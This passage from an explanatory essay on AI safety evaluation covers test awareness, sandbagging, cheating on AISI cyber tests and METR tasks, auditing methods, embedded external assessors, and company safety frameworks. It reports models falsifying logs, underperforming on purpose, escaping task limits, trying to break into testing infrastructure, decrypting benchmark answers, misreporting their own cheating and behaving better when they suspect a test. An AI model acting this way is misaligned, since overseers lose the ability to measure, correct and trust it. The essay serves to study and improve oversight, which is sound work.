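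*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both whether models can recognise a test when asked and whether they raise the possibility unprompted. Apollo and OpenAI had looked at the second question in September 2025 by running alignment tests on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during an experimental stretch of its training. That stretch rewarded o3 for solving hard problems and came before any safety training. The share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training had included no such tests.

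A follow-up by OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), looks for the cause. It uses "metagaming" for any reasoning about grading or oversight that goes outside the task's story. Metagaming rose on tests of ability as well as tests of alignment, and in one test it rose while total reasoning stayed about the same, so the model wasn't just thinking longer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that thinking about how an answer will be graded helps a model score well, in which case developers will keep producing metagaming by accident.

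Training can also produce awareness in other ways. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn says that Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness seems to have come mostly from its alignment training. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to near American levels within a few months.

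The Apollo and OpenAI study found that recognising a test changed how often o3 misbehaved, which makes improvements hard to interpret. In a test where o3 could falsify a log to avoid a penalty, it misbehaved in 95.2% of attempts late in the experimental run but 0.7% by release. Metagaming also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had stopped writing down what it had worked out about the test.

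Models' written statements that they are being tested can't explain every improvement, though. According to the Longterm Wiki, training against scheming cut o3's covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, while stated awareness rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. A rise of 2.2 percentage points is too small to account for a fall of 12.6, so awareness could explain the fall only if o3 often recognised the test without writing that it had.

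### Sandbagging

To test for sandbagging, the researchers gave o3 a set of questions and told it that a score above a threshold would stop its deployment. It deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of attempts late in the experimental run and in 10.8% by release, after alignment training. They also ran the reverse test, in which a low score would stop deployment. The model's reasoning about the test grew over the training run only in the first version, where it had a reason to do badly.

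If a model underperformed in a tenth of its attempts, its average score wouldn't change much. A model that could solve 60% of a set of tasks would still solve about 54%, and testers who took the best of several attempts would probably notice nothing wrong. A model that underperformed every time on one dangerous subject would be a much bigger problem. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, considers that a misaligned model might do this to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces.

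Evaluators can't tell from a low score alone why a model did badly. In November 2026, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrusted AI systems, wrote that OpenAI had disclosed that its Astra model consistently did worse on safety and alignment tasks than on capability tasks. Sandbagging could produce that pattern, but so could less practice at alignment research, which has fewer problems with checkable answers.

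### Cheating and the score it leaves behind

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. In these tests, a model must break into a simulated system, within stated limits, to find a hidden string of characters. AISI counted an attempt as cheating if the model went outside those limits or did something the rules prohibited. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't the target, and probed the testing software for the answer.

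AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with 475 runs each, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). It used a language model to read the full record of each run, and checked this monitor against cases of cheating that people had found by hand. All five models tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, or about 67, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The counts are lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating.

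More capable models didn't cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter a lot. But a capable model can do more damage when it cheats. AISI had set up one test wrongly, making it impossible to solve. During that test, a model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. The attempt failed, but AISI says it might have succeeded against a less secure system.

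Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated doesn't help much. Models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. The US government's CAISI has built a tool that searches its old transcripts for cheating.

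When testers catch the cheating, they still have to decide how to score it. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual set-up. For example, it hid code in its draft submissions to expose a task's secret tests, and it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

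| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not given |

None of these is a good measurement. Counting cheats as failures assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, so the result may be too low. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

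METR therefore considers none of the three robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying on benchmark scores OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but METR's own test contributed little to it.

Recognising a test can also help a model cheat on it. Claude Opus 4.6 raised its score this way on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. It noticed that one question was oddly specific and began to suspect that it came from a benchmark. The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions* reports that the model then identified the benchmark, found the code that showed how the answers were encrypted, and decrypted them.

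### How much a pass is worth

The earlier calculation of how many clean trials it takes to rule out a rare failure assumes that a bad model would fail at some steady rate. When a model may recognise the test, the chance that the test would catch a misaligned model matters more. Pan called this chance "assessment reliability" in July 2026, and a developer needs to estimate it before treating a pass as reassuring.

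Some invented numbers make the point. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are misaligned, and that a test wrongly fails 5% of the other 900. If its reliability is 20%, it catches 20 misaligned models and passes 80, along with 855 good ones. The chance that a model which passed is misaligned is then

80 ÷ (80 + 855) ≈ 8.6%

Before the test, the chance was 10%. The developer has paid for an evaluation, got the result it wanted, and learned almost nothing.

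| Chance of catching a misaligned model | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 of 100 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50 of 100 | 5.5% |
| 20% | 80 of 100 | 8.6% |
| 5% | 95 of 100 | 10% |

In the last row the test fails good and bad models equally often, so a pass carries no information at all.

More tests help only if they miss different models. Ten tests that each catch 20 of the 100 misaligned models would together catch about 89 if their misses were independent. But if 80 of the models pass because they recognise tests, and all ten tests are equally recognisable, the same 80 will pass every time.

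A test can also become less reliable without anyone noticing. If it catches 80 of 100 misaligned models in one generation and 20 of 100 in the next, because the newer ones recognise it, recorded failures fall by three quarters even though the models are no better aligned. METR raises this possibility for OpenAI's models. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible faults, including attempts to conceal misbehaviour, somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported them and would presumably detect worse ones. METR says it might become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, since they could have learned to evade detection.

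This can seem like an argument that no result could satisfy, since better training would also produce fewer faults. METR answers that somebody has to check whether the monitoring still works, which takes deep access to the developer's internal systems. Its reassurance about GPT-5.6 Sol seems the weaker half of the argument, because catching a model that cheats openly is poor evidence that monitoring would catch one that carefully hides its cheating.

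### When models behave worse in tests

Models can also look worse in a test than in real use, although the evidence above suggests that recognition makes them look too good. An OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published in November 2026 and described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six respected them less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points.

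The models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0–83.7% of test attempts, depending on the model, compared with 4.6–23.5% of real cases. Their inference about the test's purpose mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected them 61.3% of the time. When it inferred that the test was about resisting prompt injection, it respected them only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it treated the warning as a planted instruction that it was supposed to ignore.

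OpenAI adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in production. The test could therefore still help a developer choose between two versions, even if the absolute numbers were wrong. Regression testing mostly requires this kind of comparison, so it would be a mistake to discard such tests just because models recognise them.

But the study covered only six models, and Hsu and Arnesen say they could only approximately match tests to real cases. The study also concerns a fault that these models apparently had no reason to hide. A model trying to pass would give whatever answer it inferred was right, and a more capable model would infer correctly more often. In OpenAI's own figures, correct guesses were already associated with much better behaviour.

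*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post, offers a hint that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In an environment designed to tempt Anthropic's models into taking a shortcut, adding one line to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also rarely cheated in most of peralice's other temptation tests, yet it cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws. The work took a couple of days, its main comparison uses a single environment, and peralice calls it "very tentative". If the result holds up, a developer relying on temptation tests would have greatly overestimated the model's honesty.

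### More realistic tests

The most direct remedy is to make tests look like real use, because a model that can't tell the two apart can't misbehave in only one of them. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, point out that prompts written for a test can be recognisable as tests, and turn to real conversations to complement them.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them. When the task involves tools, a second model imitates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the files and a record of the original session. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models suspected a test about as rarely in these simulations as they did in production. In 11 cases, the frequency of a type of misbehaviour had changed by at least half,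 and the simulations predicted the new rate better than the previous model's production rate did in 8 of them. The simulations also gave better predictions than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in all four cases compared.

These are good results for common faults. Rare ones may never come up in the recorded conversations, and last year's conversations contain no examples of a model using abilities or permissions introduced since. The model may also work out that the environment is fake if an imitated tool reports that a file exists and later that it doesn't. OpenAI expects better models to spot such slips more easily. Anthropic also builds test scenarios from real internal transcripts. According to Business Standard, it concedes that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers can measure, and it doesn't want its case for safety to rest on realism alone.

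### Planting faults for the auditors to find

Testers can estimate how reliable a test is by running it on some models they know to be faulty. In a blind auditing game, one team trains a fault into some models and leaves others alone, and a second team tries to identify the faulty ones. The share of faulty models the second team catches is an estimate of reliability, and the share of good models it wrongly flags is the false-alarm rate.

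The games so far suggest that audits are fairly unreliable when auditors can only talk to the model. With the AuditBench agent's 37% success rate and the same invented 5% false-alarm rate, a pass would lower the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 7%.

Small games also produce imprecise estimates. A team that catches 14 of 20 faulty models has a measured reliability of 70%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 88%. More seriously, if the faulty models don't recognise tests, the game will overestimate how well the auditors would do against a model that does. The first team should therefore also train some of its models to behave well whenever they detect an audit, though the accuracy of the estimate will depend on how closely these models imitate a real model that recognises tests.

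### Looking for recognition inside the model

A model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Researchers can look for this unstated recognition in the numbers the model computes as it works. They compare these numbers for test transcripts and ordinary conversations, find a pattern that distinguishes the two, and suppress it while the model takes an alignment test. If the model then behaves worse, its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

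Anthropic suppressed this pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the Longterm Wiki, this reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested from about 80% to between 0 and 40%, depending on the test, and misbehaviour rose from 0%, the rate an ordinary test would have shown, to between 1% and 9%.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage of its system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. With awareness suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did without any intervention, but less than Sonnet 4.5. Damaging a model's computations at random might make it behave badly for reasons unrelated to tests, but when Anthropic suppressed random patterns as a control, the effects were much smaller.

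Anthropic also used a tool called an activation oracle, which uses a model's internal activations to estimate whether it has recognised a test without saying so in its written reasoning. In a scenario that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the tool indicated very high rates of this unwritten awareness. Counts based on written reasoning, including the 20.6% for o3, could therefore be far too low.

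Suppressing recognition doesn't yet give a reliable rate of real-world misbehaviour. In some of the Sonnet 4.5 tests, the model still stated awareness of being tested as much as 40% of the time, half the original rate. A model may also represent "this is a test" in more than one way, so the method can miss misbehaviour that would appear if the model didn't recognise the test. It can also overstate misbehaviour, because the altered model differs slightly from the one the company will release. Training a model until the pattern disappears would be worse. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that this could teach the model to avoid detection, and testers would lose the signal they had been using.

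## Who does the testing, and how much are they allowed to see?

To check whether a model recognises tests without saying so, researchers need the numbers it computes as it runs. To find out how it learned to do that, they may need its training records. Only the developer has these, so what outsiders can discover depends on what the developer agrees to show them. The terms of that access became the subject of a public dispute in autumn 2026.

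### Companies, governments, research groups and contractors

A developer's own team can see almost everything, can start before a model has finished training, and works alongside the engineers who would fix a fault. Its weakness is the conflict of interest that Feffer and colleagues described. A rival's staff have similar skills and less reason to be lenient. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its in-house alignment tests on the other's models, with some of the safeguards outside the models switched off. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results, and OpenAI published its own at the same time. But competitors are hardly neutral, and the exercise covered only public models.

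Government institutes have no product to sell, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits them with deep expertise in national security, measurement and machine learning. This mix of expertise helped CAISI with ChatGPT Agent. Its team at first thought the two flaws it had found were useless to an attacker, and a team that knew only conventional security might have stopped there. However, OpenAI's agreements with both institutes are voluntary.

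Independent research groups tend to specialise. METR measures how long a task an agent can complete, FAR.AI attacks safeguards, and Transluce, a nonprofit lab, builds tools for analysing what agents do. Apollo Research looks for scheming, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. Apollo's *Scheming research* reports that it tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared the model with earlier versions. Independent groups can also name the companies they compare, as FAR.AI did, whereas AISI's trends report did not name them.

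Some testers are commercial contractors. Pattern Labs was on the list of outside testers that OpenAI gave to the Future of Life Institute (2025), along with METR, Apollo and the two government institutes. Anthropic is arranging for Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to do adversarial testing and other evaluations. A contractor can supply staff that a small nonprofit doesn't have, but it also hopes the client will hire it again.

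### What deeper access can reveal

In most outside testing, testers have sent messages to a model and studied its replies, sometimes before release. OpenAI has supported such tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it had outsiders examine long autonomous tasks, deception, planning of laboratory work, and hacking. Testers with this kind of access see roughly what a user would see, so they have to guess why the model behaves as it does.

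When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it got more access, including to the model's raw reasoning, a "railfree" version, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers provided their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The report assessed whole companies instead of single releases, which suits risks that arise before any release, such as when a developer gives an unreleased model wide permissions on the company's servers. Testing the model that customers eventually get wouldn't reveal such risks.

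Access to fine-tuning, which means training a model a little further, lets testers change what the model believes and see how it then behaves. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes training the model on invented documents about a new law, under which it would face an investigation and possibly deletion if it hacked an outside company. Testers would then see whether it still did so. Another proposed experiment would teach the model that one action earns a high grade and a different one gets it deployed, to see which it prefers. Testers could describe these situations in a prompt instead, but a model might well recognise that as a test.

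Testers with the deepest access can examine the model's weights and training records and talk to the people who built it. In a hypothetical example, a grading program is meant to penalise the model during training whenever it switches off its own monitoring, but a bug makes the program miss those attempts, so the model learns that it can switch off the monitoring without being penalised.

Testers who can only send messages may never see the model switch off its monitor, especially if it behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Its raw reasoning might contain a hint, but only the training records include the attempts in which it switched off the monitor and still got full marks. Those records would show where the habit came from and which other models went through the same faulty grading. An employee might add something missing from the records, such as that a colleague noticed the grading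 bug in March and nobody stopped the training run.

In Anthropic's experiment with a planted objective, too, access to the training data seems to have made the difference.

### Two researchers at OpenAI

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with this deeper kind of access. METR and Redwood Research tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher. Both researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they worked under escort and on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

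OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public on 22 October. OpenAI could redact anything sensitive from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions independently. The evaluators found several weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

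Giving assessors access to more files achieves little if they have no time to read them. Two people working for three weeks provide six person-weeks at most. After the Hugging Face incident in July, a separate investigation by two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had even less time on site, two days at first and six in the end. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

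### Anthropic's pledge and what followed

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators as the first step of a plan to slow AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same that day, with "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors to work to. These included time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

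In negotiations, both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 14 October, METR proposed its own terms, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions.

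Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covered.

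Architecture is an awkward exception, because it can affect how well anyone can monitor a model. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic limits access to these details because evaluators may also work for other developers, although the company says it generally tries to share them when the stakes justify it. The METR team works under binding agreements and separately from the rest of METR, so that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

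These terms don't apply to everyone Anthropic calls an independent evaluator. The company is developing three tiers of access. In the lowest, evaluators investigate narrow topics and need approval to publish. In the middle tier, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. The company is also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

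Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, whereas large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. Bank examiners also work for a regulator, and the bank can't send them away. Krell would still rather have the six people than not. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

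On 5 November, METR released an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, a finding that a company would be unlikely to choose for its publicity.

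### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. OpenAI says they will get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months, or about 100 person-weeks. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on their successors. It will test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Outsiders with an ordinary account could attempt only the second claim, by trying to provoke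 subversion themselves. Checking whether training rewarded it requires training records, and checking whether it has happened during internal use requires logs of what models did inside the company.

METR's main task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It will be able to sample saved versions of the model, records of its attempts and the monitors' reports. METR sets its own priorities within that run. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again.

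Transluce will assess OpenAI's alignment tests rather than its models, to see how well the tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the developer wanted). Starting in early December, its staff will spend six weeks working with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and will see the models' raw reasoning and many old transcripts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is "not comparable" to employee-like access. A broader assessment is due to follow in early 2027.

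Goodfire, which specialises in reading models' internals, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but calling it an audit would be an overstatement.

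The terms differ a good deal between these arrangements.

| Assessor | People and time | Contact with staff | What the company may keep out of the public report | May the assessor say that cuts affected it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July | 2 for three weeks | Some technical staff | Sensitive information; only a broad summary is public | No |
| METR at Anthropic, October | 6, no end date announced | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Narrow categories set in advance | Yes |
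| Apollo at OpenAI, November | 6 for four months | Approved staff; others only after involving OpenAI | Confidential information; what employees say, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Yes |
| Transluce at OpenAI, December | Number not announced, six weeks | Approved researchers | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Yes |

### Is this the access that Altman promised?

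Critics say the assessors don't get enough access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Without these conversations, an assessor sees mostly what somebody thought to write up. Von Arx also values interviews because employees can point out what an assessor has missed.

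Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, found a footnote in the announcement that describes METR's assessment as "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under a voluntary White House accord. Mowshowitz points out that the announcement doesn't mention Altman's earlier and much stronger promise.

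Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on embedded evaluations, says assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they are checking. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

The point about standards is only partly convincing. No regulator or professional body has settled what an embedded assessor must be allowed to see, and four small pilots are a sensible way to find out. But METR had published detailed proposals a month earlier, and Anthropic had already given a team wider access without waiting for a standard. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum had already published. OpenAI's caution about trade secrets is better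 justified, because METR now works inside two direct competitors. However, Anthropic faced the same problem and dealt with it by separating the team.

OpenAI's programme has the advantage of using four groups with different methods, which are less likely to share a blind spot than one group with excellent access. Apollo's question about whether training rewards subversion is also among the most important anyone has asked of a developer. Still, Mowshowitz seems right to be glad that credible assessors will do this work, and to think that it doesn't fulfil what Altman promised.

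### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides the devices and workspace. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's protocols also include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as money. METR needs developers' cooperation to do its most valuable work, and a company that disliked a report could decline to invite it back. Evaluators also take work from both governments and companies. Apollo Research has developed deception tests under contract to the UK institute, according to its own early account of its work, while also testing and advising AI companies. This gives it useful experience and makes it less dependent on any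 one client, but a company whose models it tests may later become a client.

Developers choose their assessors. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff, whom it can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such screening is reasonable for people who will handle secrets, but it could also keep out critics. Even developers who choose fairly are likely to pick from the few organisations with enough expertise, so the same ones will work for several companies and can repeat their mistakes at each. ITPro names a single testing firm, Irregular, as the source of the misconfigurations that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A second team could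 catch the first one's mistakes by repeating its tests, if the developer gave it access.

A report with no serious findings is weaker evidence of safety if the company can remove findings before publication. Suppose that assessors would report a serious fault at 80% of the companies that have one, and wrongly report one at 10% of those that don't. A clean report then divides the odds of a fault by 4.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.2). If companies could quietly remove half of all serious findings, 60% of the faulty companies and 95% of the others would have clean reports. A clean report would then divide the odds by only about 1.6 (0.95 ÷ 0.6).

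Redactions do much less damage when testers have the right to say that a redaction affected their conclusions, because readers then know not to treat the report as complete. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Transluce can likewise say publicly whether redactions affected its conclusions. A more serious limit is that it cannot publish results about internal-only models, which are often a company's newest and which outsiders cannot otherwise test. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, so somebody with authority over the company will at least have read it. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

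Earlier agreements gave OpenAI even more control. METR disclosed that its post about GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. The approved post still reported the model's frequent cheating, and the summary of the July pilot also contained bad news. OpenAI hasn't removed everything embarrassing, then, but readers can't tell whether it removed anything worse.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

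Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

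Formal confirmation protects the public from office gossip and gives OpenAI a chance to correct misunderstandings. But an employee has little reason to report a problem through management if management would rather keep it quiet.

Recent events may make OpenAI's staff more hesitant to speak to assessors. Before the November announcement, the company fired three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to NPR. The three later said they feared that OpenAI was backing away from embedded evaluation, and Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. None of this establishes that OpenAI fired Korbak for helping the evaluators, but employees may be wary even without proof.

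OpenAI has faced such fears before. In May 2024, the company dropped contract clauses that required employees to stay silent and allowed it to take back their stock options, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Altman said he wanted staff to feel comfortable raising concerns. The private interviews METR proposed in October would help with that, but OpenAI would know about any interview with an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list.

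## How do test results decide whether a company trains or releases a model?

Most red-team findings go to the developer, which also has the strongest commercial reasons to release the model. The leading companies have therefore published safety frameworks that state in advance what they will do if tests reveal a dangerous ability.

A framework sets a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability, and describes how staff will test whether a model has reached it. It also specifies what safeguards a model above the threshold needs and who decides whether they are good enough. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls such rules "if-then commitments". For example, if a model can break into well-protected software by itself, then the company won't release it until safeguards can stop criminals from using that ability.

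Karnofsky compares the first frameworks to an early version of a software product. A mature science of AI risk could take decades to develop, so he wants companies to try out rough rules and revise them as they notice problems. He suggests that critics worry less about a framework's lack of rigour and more about how often the company revises it and whether the company eventually answers the questions the framework left open.

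### Three companies' rules

OpenAI has substantially revised its Preparedness Framework. Under the 2023 version, the company could release a model only if its risk score with safeguards in place was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or below (quoted in MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models*, 2023). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the levels to two, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so it needs safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes, so it also needs safeguards during development.

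In both cases the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This wording leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies it than the 2023 rule did. The 2023 rule required scoring the model again on the same scale with its safeguards in place, so a reader could see whether the score had fallen.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk doesn't rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

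Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a firmer promise, to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies heavily on published risk reports, such as the August report that SecureBio is reviewing.

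The argument for the change is that a careful company which stops alone may leave the frontier to rivals who take fewer precautions. The argument against it is that a promise to pause matters most in a close race, when companies are most tempted to skip safeguards, and that is when Anthropic is now free to continue. A red team can show that safeguards are inadequate, but it can't measure the company's lead. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, from late September 2026, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had a clear edge among the most capable models. Anthropic would decide whether that edge was "significant".

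The change also removed the conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards were insufficient, which used to be common in these documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found such conditions in all three early frameworks it compared.

When a model reaches an "alert threshold" in Google DeepMind's framework, the company draws up a response plan, which internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve, according to the 2025 edition of *All the lab's AI safety plans*. Anthropic escalates high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to the same comparison. The companies differ in their thresholds and committees, but each makes the final decision about its own models.

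### From weak models to strong safeguards

In early 2025, companies could still justify most releases by pointing to what a model couldn't do. A model that did badly on a biology quiz was unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. Lawrence Chan of METR says in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that companies relied on this reasoning implicitly. Safeguards mattered less, because jailbreaking such a model would give an attacker little of value.

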